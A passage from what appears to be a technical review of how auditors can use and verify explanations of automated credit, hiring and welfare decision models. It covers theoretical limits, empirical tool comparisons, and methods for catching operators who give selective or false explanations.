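If the model is a linear classifier and the explanations are counterfactual, a single query is enough. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that an office flags an applicant when

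$$3a + 4b + 0c \geq 10$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three inputs. The auditor submits an applicant with $a = b = 0$, whom the office does not flag, and asks for the nearest point at which the decision changes. That point is $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1.6$, with $c$ unchanged. The changes are in the ratio 3 to 4 to 0, just like the weights, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The auditor can conclude that $c$ has no weight and that no responsive pair exists for it. There is no chance of error, however many inputs the model has.

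The result requires the counterfactual to be the nearest point in straight-line distance, which may combine values that no real person has. Explanations written for refused applicants usually aim for few changes instead. An office that followed this practice could answer "raise $b$ to 2.5", and an auditor who applied the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that $a$ doesn't matter. The classifier must also be linear. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is a smooth function, but become informative if there is a limit on how fast the function can change.

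Explanations can also reveal a model that the operator wants to keep secret. The ratio of the weights and one point on the boundary together determine every decision a linear classifier makes, so the operator reveals the whole classifier with its first answer. Such an operator therefore has the most reason to refuse the explanations that help an auditor most.

Other kinds of explanation have weaker guarantees. An anchor is a range of input values within which the model nearly always gives the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose income is below a secret threshold, and it refuses an applicant the auditor submits with an income of £20,000. A helpful anchor would be "we refuse everyone between £5,000 and £29,000", which rules out many possible thresholds. But "we refuse everyone between £5,000 and £20,000" is equally true, and the auditor could have worked it out from the refusal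 alone. Yadav and colleagues show that with unhelpful anchors, auditing a linear classifier takes about as many queries as learning it without any explanations, a number that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With typical anchors, their auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the weights equally well on a standard dataset of incomes.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the suspected input on the path and, if it isn't there, changes an answer to reach a different branch. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree. On average, the search was much shorter. In a tree of 1,030 nodes trained on credit defaults, it took 54 queries to find that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. These averages were measured on three datasets with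 a truthful operator, but an operator who can choose among true explanations might well prefer unhelpful ones.

### Checking the explanations themselves

If the operator might give false explanations, the auditor has to check them, and this can take more cases than the explanations save. Measuring an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 cases from inside the anchor's range, according to the formula that Yadav and colleagues use. About 300 random pairs could answer the original question. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects the operator to lie should not use anchors.

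Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how much data an auditor needs to check explanations when the auditor cannot choose the cases. They define a local explanation as a region around a person together with a simple rule that should describe the model there. For example, in "We refuse nearly all tenants who earn less than £20,000", the region is tenants with incomes below £20,000 and the rule is "refuse". Anchors fit this definition, as do explanations that approximate the model near one person by a weighted sum, such as those from the widely used LIME. Shapley values do not, because they come with no definite region.

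The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the lender in fact approves 30% of tenants below £20,000, the loss is 0.3. The auditor sets a limit $\gamma$ on acceptable loss, perhaps 0.1, and wants to know what share of the population receives explanations that reach or exceed it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x}\Big[\Pr_{x'}\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big] \geq \gamma\Big]$$

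Here $f$ is the model, $R_x$ is the region for person $x$, $g_x$ is the rule, and $x'$ is another person drawn from the population. This share is the explainability loss. Locality, written $\lambda$, is the share of the population in the smallest region.

The auditor receives $n$ randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and nothing else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate of the explainability loss is wrong with probability at least one third, whenever

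$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give a method that succeeds with an amount of data that grows at the same rate, so small regions are the real obstacle.

If a region holds a millionth of the population, a sample of 10,000 cases will contain on average 0.01 cases from it. There is then about a 99% chance that the auditor has nobody to compare with the person who received the explanation, and so cannot tell whether the rule was made up. Finding 100 comparable people would take about 100 million cases. If the region held 1% of the population, the same 10,000 cases would include about 100 of them. Combining evidence from thousands of tiny regions does not always work, because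 the proof constructs models for which a few cases per region contain no information about the loss.

The regions that explanations cover shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. In one artificial example, the population lies on three concentric spheres and the model treats the middle one differently from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any explanation made of a ball and a linear rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers, or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 14 inputs, that is one person in 1.6 million. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) reaches a similar negative conclusion for anchors using a different theoretical approach.

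Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users, even with a charity to coordinate them, can never verify such explanations, and that verification requires an auditor with more access to the model. Their result applies closely to a lawyer who collects clients' explanations under the GDPR. The lawyer has less than black-box access, because clients cannot reapply with altered incomes. An auditor who can submit invented applications has an advantage, because they can place a thousand inside one tiny region. They would still need to know which invented applicants resemble real ones, because the loss is a share of the actual population.

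"Never" is too strong for simple systems. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable when a model uses a small table of inputs, but this exception does not cover credit models with hundreds of inputs. A set of explanations that passes the test could still mislead people, for example by describing the region correctly but leaving out the input that matters most to them.

### When averages mislead

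Global explanations avoid the problem of tiny regions because they cover everyone, but an accurate one may be too long to read. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives bounds under which the length needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice, auditors settle for short summaries, usually averages, in which opposite effects can cancel out.

Suppose that a hiring model gives every applicant under 50 a score of 0.5. Being over 50 raises the score by 0.2 for men and lowers it by 0.2 for women, and half of the applicants are women. To draw the partial-dependence curve for age, the auditor sets everyone's age to under 50 and gets an average of 0.5. Setting it to over 50 gives

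$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$$

Being older lowers the model's output by 0.2 for every woman, but the curve is flat, so the model appears to ignore age. Separate curves for men and women would reveal the effect, but only to an auditor who thought to split the data by sex. Curves for each individual would show that the effect differs between people, but not who those people are.

Shapley values do better here but still understate the effect of age. If half of each sex is over 50, age receives an attribution of magnitude 0.05 for every applicant, so the auditor learns that the model uses age. However, changing an applicant's age moves the score by 0.2, four times the attribution.

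The curve also depends on whose records the auditor uses. For the same model, being over 50 appears to raise scores by 0.12 if 80% of the records belong to men, and to lower them by 0.12 if 80% belong to women. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, stress this dependence on data that the auditor often did not choose. In their simulation of 2,000 job seekers, 63% of one gender applied but only 23% of the other. Age raised the chance of an interview for one gender and lowered it for the other. A model trained only on those who applied produced a different curve for experience from one trained on the whole population, and an auditor who sees only the applicants' records cannot detect the difference.

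They add that an auditor cannot draw a curve for gender if gender is not an input to the model, even when another input acts as a proxy for it, as experience does in the simulation.

Hansen and Loftus question the use of any model-agnostic explanation in a black-box audit. Their examples don't support a conclusion quite that general, since they show that a method can fail but not how often. Cancellation is also easy to fix by plotting the groups separately. The missing job seekers are a harder problem, because querying a model can't reveal who never applied.

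### What feature attributions leave undecided

The attribution in the Shapley example understated an effect, but an attribution can also have the wrong sign. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an auditor can safely infer little from attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. It is linear if it treats each input separately whenever the model only adds up separate effects. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks.

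With only one input, completeness alone fixes the attribution:

$$\text{attribution} = f(x) - \text{average score}$$

Suppose two models each give a score of 0.5 to an applicant with an income of £30,000. Their scores are identical for incomes between £25,000 and £35,000, and rise with income. The first model gives low scores to most other people, so its average score is 0.3 and the applicant's income gets an attribution of +0.2. The second has an average of 0.7, so the attribution is −0.2. An auditor who took a positive sign to mean "more income would help" would be right about the first model and wrong about the second, although both treat this applicant the same way. Models that behave differently can also produce the same attribution. A third model could have an average of 0.3 and scores that fall as income rises past £30,000, and its attribution would also be +0.2.

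Bilodeau and colleagues extend this idea to many inputs. Suppose the auditor uses attributions to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near one person, such as whether it uses or ignores a particular input. An auditor who guesses at random will flag models that use the input at the same rate as models that ignore it. The theorem shows that no rule based on these attributions alone can guarantee a better balance of correct and false flags. It assumes that the model could come from a rich family, as neural networks do, and that the average includes people far from the case in question. The input must also take more than a few values, so the theorem covers income or age but not a yes-or-no input such as "moved in the past year".

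Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions might work for most models, even without a guarantee for all of them. They studied a very simple family of one-input curves with a single random coefficient, and the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual inputs can fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and suggests assigning credit to whole groups of inputs instead.

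None of this makes the underlying question unanswerable. An auditor who wants to know whether an input matters near one person can change it and look. Suppose the score cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. If the auditor tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

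and there are no false alarms. With $L = 1$, a change of up to 5% in the input and an effect of 1% in the output, five tries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when the auditor must vary several inputs together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten inputs take roughly 20,000 model runs for a 90% chance. That is affordable for an auditor who can query the model automatically, but hopeless for one who has to fill in application forms. Either way, black-box access and a precise question accomplish something that a table of attributions cannot. It follows that an audit report should not cite a near-zero attribution as proof that a model ignores an input.

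### Explanations aimed at the suspected harm

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask which summary of a lender's scoring function a regulator should demand. In their economic model, the lender builds a complicated function to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants both accuracy and a smaller difference between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. The regulator cannot take in the full function and sees only a linear regression of the scores on a few variables.

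The regulator chooses the variables and sets the regression coefficients that the lender's scores must produce. The lender then picks the most accurate function that satisfies this constraint. In equilibrium, the regulator controls how scores vary with the chosen variables, and the lender decides how they vary with everything else. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must explain scores in terms of college degrees. The company can fix the weight of a degree, but the manager's algorithm can still penalise gaps in a CV, so the disparity remains if women have more gaps.

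A regulator could instead require a simple model that uses only a few variables. Let $f$ be the lender's preferred function, $f^P$ the regulator's, and $z$ the few variables. If the regulator would use the same variables either way, allowing complexity and constraining the explanation is better for the regulator exactly when

$$\min_{\beta} E\big[(f - f^P - z'\beta)^2\big] < \min_{\beta} E\big[(f^P - z'\beta)^2\big]$$

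The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the variables fail to capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that they fail to capture. A ban on complexity therefore makes sense only if the disagreement is large or hard to describe.

In their second theorem, Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does best with variables that capture the disagreement. Explanation tools usually aim instead to reproduce as much of the model's behaviour as possible. If the worry is a disparity between groups, the best variables are those that best predict group membership, even if others are more informative about repayment. In the hiring example, an auditor should ask about CV gaps, although degrees explain more of the overall variation in scores.

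They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables each, holding back a fifth of the files for evaluation. Explanations used five variables, and the simulated lender approved everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The gaps in the table are majority minus minority, in percentage points.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Prediction error |
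|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, explanation of average behaviour | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, explanation aimed at group differences | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Regulator's preferred five-variable model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the approval gap with a small loss of accuracy, but the gap in average scores stayed at 4.0 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. The approval gap could therefore reopen if the lender moved its threshold or used scores to set interest rates.

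The model makes other assumptions that favor the regulator. The regulator knows the relevant population data and can enforce exact coefficients, and the lender wants accuracy rather than discrimination for its own sake. The credit files cover only people who obtained a card, and Blattner and colleagues inferred their ethnicity from names and addresses. The regulator must also know in advance which harm to look for. A targeted explanation that captures ethnic disparities may miss a disparity by age, so an auditor with several suspicions needs several explanations. Even so, the general advice to name the harm before choosing the explanation seems sound.

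### Auditing an operator who may lie

Most of these results assume truthful answers, and an auditor cannot tell from the answers alone whether the operator has substituted a different model. The auditor needs some independent evidence, and three papers from August and September 2026 clarify how much protection different kinds of evidence provide.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a certificate can be from the truth if the auditor examines a limited number of cases and never returns. They assume only that the model in use agrees with the audited one on the cases examined. Let $B$ be the number of those cases, $N$ the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap between groups if reversed, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Even with the best choice of cases, the auditor cannot rule out that the gap has grown by

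$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

Suppose an office has 500 applicants in each group and leaves 90% of one group and 70% of the other uninvestigated, a gap of 20 points. Reversing the decisions for the 50 people investigated in the favoured group and the 350 not investigated in the other would widen the gap, so $N = 400$. An auditor who examines 200 of these cases still cannot exclude an increase of $200/500$, or 40 points. Real models are less flexible than the theorem allows, and in experiments with two common types of model the possible increase was smaller but did not disappear. An auditor who wants a lasting guarantee must therefore sample live decisions after the certificate is issued.

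*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed to make false answers easier to catch. The auditor and operator agree on a large set of cases. The operator records its decision on every case and commits to the record cryptographically, so it cannot change an answer later. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random subset, using a technique that hides the selection from the operator. For some of these cases, the auditor already knows the real decision, perhaps from applicants' letters.

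The benefit of this check to the auditor depends on how many answers are false. If 0.5% are false, 50 known cases that the operator cannot recognise have a 22% chance of exposing at least one. If 5% are false, the chance is 92%. Hiding the subset should force an operator to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. On data about credit cards, criminal defendants and online hate speech, Godinot and colleagues calculate that the chance of detection often roughly doubles. They used a formula for how many false answers would be enough to pass, which does not prove that fewer would fail. The check is also weak when the protected group is small. When the group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known answers.

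The operator can also evaluate most of the cases without being trusted. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who wants to verify a claimed rate, such as "70% of our flags are correct", to within a margin $g$. Working alone, the auditor would have to evaluate about $1/g^2$ cases, or 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point. With the operator's help, the auditor still draws about 10,000 cases at random, but the operator reports the result for each and the auditor rechecks only a number proportional to $1/g$. If the reported rate is off by a percentage point, at least 1% of the individual results must be false, and 300 random rechecks will find one with 95% probability. This considerably reduces the work of auditing a welfare office, where each recheck may require a new investigation by a caseworker.

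Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor generally cannot also reduce the number of fresh cases. The exception is when both sides agree to use artificial data, but then the result holds only for the artificial population. They assume that the operator settled on the model before the audit and does not change it. Honest disagreement also limits precision. If the office's caseworkers and the auditor's caseworkers disagree on 2% of files, the auditor can separate acceptable claims from false ones only when the two are more than four percentage points apart.

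All three methods check decisions or rates. *ExpProof* (2025) also checks explanations. It describes a bank that commits to its model and then sends each customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a cryptographic proof that it computed both correctly from that model. The customer can check the proof without learning the model's weights, which removes much of the conflict between secrecy and verification. But a correctly computed explanation can still describe the model badly, because the proof doesn't cover the local loss.

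### What the theorems leave out

Yadav and colleagues restrict their framework to "testable properties", which two models must share if they give the same decision for every possible input. Feature sensitivity is testable, but a developer's motive, such as choosing postcode because it predicts ethnicity, is not, because two developers could arrive at identical models for different reasons. An auditor needs emails, design documents and other outside-the-box material to establish motive.

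The theorems also cover only the model, not the staff and rules around it. Blattner and colleagues suggest that regulators could combine explanations with penalties for bad outcomes. But those outcomes become known late, and a regulator may be unable to tell whether a bad model or bad luck caused them.

Researchers have to measure how often real models resemble the worst cases, and how much more auditors find when they have more access. The gap between worst-case and typical anchors shows that the results can completely change the practical advice. In all of these proofs, the auditor is also a procedure that draws the right conclusion from whatever it receives, whereas a human auditor may misread an accurate explanation or trust a bad one because it looks plausible.

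## Tests of whether explanations describe the model correctly

Laboratory tests can show how explanation tools perform on ordinary models, where the worst cases in the theorems may be rare. The main obstacle is that researchers have no list of correct explanations to compare the tools' output with. If a credit model has hundreds of inputs, nobody has an independent record of its true reasons for refusing someone. Researchers therefore have to check whether the model behaves as it would if the explanation were right.

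### Credit models and an honest operator

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports tests that FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, ran with researchers from Stanford's business school. The tests covered tools from seven companies, as well as two free programs, LIME and SHAP (which calculates Shapley values). Nobody in the study had a reason to hide how the models worked.

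The researchers used credit-bureau records to build four models that predict whether a credit card applicant will default within two years. The two simple models were a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, and a small neural network. The other two, a larger neural network and a collection of decision trees, used all 652 inputs in the data. Some companies added their own models.

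The first task came from US law, which requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons. Regulators discourage lenders from giving more than four. The researchers took 3,000 applicants whom one of the models had refused, because it put their chance of default above 10%, and asked each tool for the four inputs that drove each refusal. They then checked the answers in two ways:

- **Nearest neighbours.** For each refused applicant, they found other applicants who were as similar as possible on the four named inputs. If those inputs really drove the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbours too.
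- **Perturbation.** They changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell.

The table gives average results for the complex models. The SHAP row covers the four tools that named the inputs contributing most towards refusal.

| How the tool chose four inputs | Neighbours the model would accept | Change in predicted chance of default | Applicants accepted after the change |
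|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

On these models, LIME was hardly better than picking inputs at random. Two other versions of SHAP also did worse than the four in the table, with up to 24% of neighbours accepted. They ranked inputs by the absolute size of their contribution, so they could list an input that counted in an applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. An auditor who reads only "the lender uses SHAP" can't tell which version produced the reasons. The choice of tool mattered less for the simple models, where the weaker tools also performed well.

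Even with the best tools, improving the named inputs overturned only about one refusal in eight. A complex model spreads its weight over many related inputs, so improving one alone has little effect. Neighbours who match on the named inputs tend to resemble the applicant on the related ones too, so the first test gives a more favourable result. Blattner, Stark and colleagues also asked companies to find each applicant a feasible path to acceptance within a year. For complex models, the companies often failed unless they changed many inputs or made impractically large changes. Four accurate reasons for a refusal are therefore a poor guide to what the applicant should do next.

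The second task is closer to a discrimination audit. The tools had to identify the inputs behind the gap in predictions between non-Hispanic white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The successful tools combined how strongly an input was associated with group membership with how heavily the model relied on it. Tools that considered only the association, or that measured the effect of dropping one input at a time, did poorly. When the researchers equalised the distribution of the best tools' chosen inputs across the two groups, the gap shrank considerably.

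Good tools often agreed on at least five of the top ten inputs, and most of the remaining disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another might name mortgage payments 60 days late. An auditor should therefore compare groups of related inputs before concluding that one of two explanations is wrong.

The tools were much less useful for repairing a model. Lenders with a simple model often try to reduce a disparity by removing the inputs that contribute most to it. In the study, removing the inputs the tools identified barely reduced the disparity and made predictions considerably less accurate. Automated searches that optimized for both accuracy and equality found better alternatives. A plaintiff who has to produce a less discriminatory alternative in a US disparate impact case will therefore probably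 need more than an explanation of the model.

With no known correct explanations to check against, the study could only compare tools with each other and with simple benchmarks. A tool that does better than random choice could still miss the most important input. The credit bureau also hid the names of some inputs, so the study could not test how lenders translate "input 412" into a reason an applicant can understand. That translation could make a faithful list of inputs misleading.

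### When measures of fidelity disagree

The two FinRegLab tests ranked the tools in broadly the same order, but measures of fidelity can also conflict. For example, a lender's model might give a risk score of 0.5 to anyone who has missed a payment and 0.8 to anyone with both high debts and a low income. If both rules apply, the model uses the higher score, and if neither applies, the score is 0. An applicant who meets all three conditions therefore scores 0.8. One explanation names the missed payment as the main reason for this score, and another names the high debts.

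An auditor could keep only the fact an explanation names and measure how much of the score remains. The missed payment alone gives 0.5 and high debts alone give 0, so this test favors the first explanation, which names the missed payment. The auditor could instead remove the named fact and measure how far the score falls. The score stays at 0.8 without the missed payment but falls to 0.5 without the high debts, so this test favors the second explanation, which names the high debts.

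Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two standard measures can produce opposite rankings, and that a third, which checks whether attributions predict changes in the score, can conflict with both. They express eight measures in a common form and argue that the conflicts are not measurement errors. "The missed payment was the reason" can mean that it was enough to produce a high score or that the score would have been lower without it. In this case, the first meaning is partly true and the second is false. An auditor cannot use any of the measures to determine which meaning the lender intended, so the auditor has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean and then choose a measure that tests it.

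The law sometimes narrows the choice of test. US rules require a refusal notice to describe factors the lender actually considered and to include every principal reason. An auditor of such notices would therefore want a test that penalises omissions, for instance by varying the inputs the notice did not name and checking whether the score changes.

The rules also leave open how to find an applicant's weakest points. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same person different reasons and both comply. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to divide the difference between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile. They concluded that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but does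 not settle others.

### Operators with something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. A lender trying to understand its own model is in a cooperative context and has good reason to pick the best tool. In an adversarial context, the people who give and receive the explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan prefers an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can usually find such an explanation without lying, because it makes several defensible choices that affect the result.

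The bank chooses the explanation method. In one experiment, four methods explained the same model prediction about a person's income. A version of SHAP gave a large weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains.

The company explaining a decision chooses the method's settings and, if the method produces several answers, which of them to give. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of a single model's decision for each person, and the bank could give an applicant any of them.

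Explanations also depend on which model is chosen. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on records of diabetes patients, and the models' predictions agreed in 94% of cases. Even when both models made the same prediction for the same patient, SHAP could give quite different attributions. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. Both sets of explanations may be correct, since they describe different models. But a bank with two equally accurate models can deploy the one whose explanations look better.

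SHAP needs a reference population to compare the person with. In an artificial example with two groups, switching the reference population from one group's records to everyone's moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another. An auditor would struggle to show that either choice was improper.

These experiments show that operators have discretion, but they provide little evidence of how much a typical bank has. They used small public datasets, and several results illustrate only a single person's case. In the FinRegLab tests, the best tools mostly agreed once the researchers grouped related inputs. This is only modestly reassuring, because a bank with something to hide could choose a worse tool. Some operators might also produce deliberately misleading explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that researchers have repeatedly shown standard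 tools can be manipulated to make a biased model look harmless.

### Whether an auditor still needs explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent auditor who can check the operator's explanations no longer needs them. To check whether an explanation reflects how the model behaves, the auditor must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. With that access, the auditor could compare refusal rates between groups, or change an applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes, and the explanation would add nothing to either test.

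Even with the source code and training data, an auditor could confirm only that the bank ran SHAP correctly, not that SHAP was the right method or that the bank chose the right reference population. The lower bound for local explanations implies that an auditor with less access often cannot check the explanations at all. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations from an operator with opposing interests are either redundant or harmful, because they can make an arbitrary decision look justified.

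Auditors can use explanations to decide where to test. Direct tests cover only what the auditor thinks to check, and a model with 652 inputs has 212,226 pairs of inputs that might interact. In the benefits office, a comparison of flag rates would show the gap between the groups but not its source. A ranking of inputs would point to the recent move, and the auditor could confirm its effect with two queries. Blattner, Stark and colleagues similarly recommend lists of drivers to show developers which inputs need close investigation.

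This reply works best when the auditor produces the explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and object only to letting the operator design them. The credit simulation in *Unpacking the Black Box* also supports giving this task to the auditor. In it, Blattner and colleagues let the regulator choose which variables the explanation covered.

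An operator's own explanations can still be useful as admissions. A bank has no reason to invent an explanation that shows it penalised someone for her sex, so an auditor should take such an explanation seriously. An explanation that shows no discrimination deserves much less weight, because a bank that had discriminated would want to give one too.

Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to local post-hoc explanations. They expect much of it not to apply to interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models with an uncooperative operator. Sometimes the auditor has to judge the explanation itself. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, companies in the EU have had to explain certain automated decisions accurately, and a regulator cannot enforce that requirement by testing only the decisions.

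### Detecting selective explanations

An operator with 100 valid counterfactuals can give the applicant the one that suits the operator best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that the operator's real rule for ranking the candidates does not rank first. Such a rule might, for example, rank first the counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs.

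They give the example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job and is refused a loan. The lender's model would have accepted her if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. It would also have accepted her if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31. The first counterfactual changes two inputs and the second changes three. A lender that prefers fewer changes should therefore give her the first, which reveals that the model uses sex.

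But the lender could look at both counterfactuals and then announce a different rule, such as ranking them by their total distance from her after putting all the inputs on a common scale. The first is 1.044 away and the second is 1.025 away, so the second now ranks first. Distance is a standard criterion, so the announced rule would not look suspicious.

How well an auditor can detect that an operator is avoiding certain counterfactual explanations depends on the auditor's access to the procedure that generates them. Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access. They tested the first two on US census data and analysed the third mathematically. In the tests, the operator avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

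An auditor with full access to the stated procedure has the model, the code, the ranking rule and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that make a random search repeatable. The auditor can regenerate every candidate and check whether the operator gave the best one. When the operator claimed to minimise distance, this check exposed the cherry-picking within ten cases. When the operator claimed to minimise the number of changes, the check found nothing in the first ten cases, because many candidates tied, but it exposed cherry-picking in eight of the first 100. A small sample can miss cherry-picking at that rate, since ten random cases have about a 57% chance of including at least one exposed case, while 50 have about a 98% chance.

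An auditor with partial access lacks some component, such as the random seeds, and has to estimate what honest explanations would look like. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs of a counterfactual tool. In each pair, one run could change any input and the other could change only inputs that were not sensitive. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average, so by that measure the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the honest ones. Results also varied more between different versions of the tool than between repeated runs of one version. An auditor who looks only for unusually poor explanations will often miss the cherry-picking.

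Some auditors have only the explanations, as when applicants pool the letters they received. Hinns and colleagues prove that these auditors cannot detect cherry-picking unless there are limits on which models and methods the operator might have used. If the operator says that it uses a simple model, however, the auditor can sometimes show that this is false. For example, suppose the operator says that it decides by a weighted sum of income and sex, but the letters show that crossing an income of €50,000 turns a refusal into an acceptance for women and an acceptance into a refusal for men. No weighted sum of income and sex can do both, so the operator's description must be false.

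Even with full access, an auditor who reproduces the stated procedure can't know which other procedures the operator tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore want operators to fix the rule and the seeds in advance, and regulators to set common standards for each industry. Those standards would need careful drafting. An operator that openly followed a rule against counterfactuals about sex would never reveal that its model uses sex, even though the rule seems sensible for advice to applicants, who can't act on such counterfactuals. An auditor with black-box access should also change the applicant's sex and check whether the result changes.

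### Scoring explanations when models predict alike

The two diabetes models that agreed on 94% of predictions show why an auditor can't infer a model's reasons from its accuracy. A good measure of fidelity should detect when such models need different explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026) shows that many existing measures do not. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) These measures compare an explanation with a supposedly correct ranking of inputs. Suppose one model gives two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. An explanation receives the same score for both because both models rank the inputs in the same order, although the first model relies more heavily on the first input.

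Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the inputs listed in an explanation can predict the model's decisions. For each person, the auditor takes the most important inputs in the explanation, finds the people in the records with the most similar values for those inputs, and uses the model's decisions about them to guess its decision about this person. The score is the share of correct guesses. AXE resembles the nearest-neighbour test in the FinRegLab study.

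In the benefits office, an explanation that names the recent move scores 1, because everyone who moved was flagged and nobody else was. An explanation that names group membership scores about 0.86. Most people in both groups were not flagged, so with enough neighbours the auditor would guess "no flag" for everyone and be right about 860 people out of 1,000. The auditor could get the same score by making that guess without the explanation, so an auditor should always compare scores with a simple benchmark.

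AXE requires a set of records, the model's decisions on them and the explanations. The auditor needs neither the model's parameters nor the ability to submit invented cases, so an operator's logs could be enough.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that discriminated by sex or race but were designed to make SHAP or LIME attribute their decisions to other features. The data concerned credit, criminal defendants and crime rates. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the planted false ones in all ten tests. Two older measures, based on how the model's output responds to changed inputs, failed in three and seven of the ten tests, an overall error rate of 50%.

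These conditions favoured AXE, because each model based its decisions on the protected characteristic alone. Correct explanations scored at least 0.955 and incorrect ones at most 0.793. The difference would probably be smaller for a credit model that combines hundreds of inputs, none of which predicts the decisions well by itself.

AXE also can't distinguish between inputs that always occur together. Suppose the office's records include "new postcode in the past year", which is true of exactly the people who moved. A model that uses the postcode and a model that uses the move would make identical decisions, and AXE would score both explanations at 1 for both models. To find out which input the model uses, an auditor would have to change one without the other, which requires black-box access. The method also assumes the recorded decisions are genuine, so an operator who falsified both the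 decisions and the explanations could still get a high score.

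## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Some checks on explanations need only an operator's logs, while others need its code. Researchers and auditors disagree about how often an auditor needs more than queries and logs. Two sets of experiments published in November 2026 measure how much the extra access helps.

### The dispute over black-box access

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only submit inputs has to guess which ones matter, so may miss rare failures. The auditor can't examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter on the model's inputs. A model can pass statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased, especially if the developer knows the tests in advance. Explanations computed from queries are often misleading. Finally, a black-box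 audit gives little help in fixing a fault.

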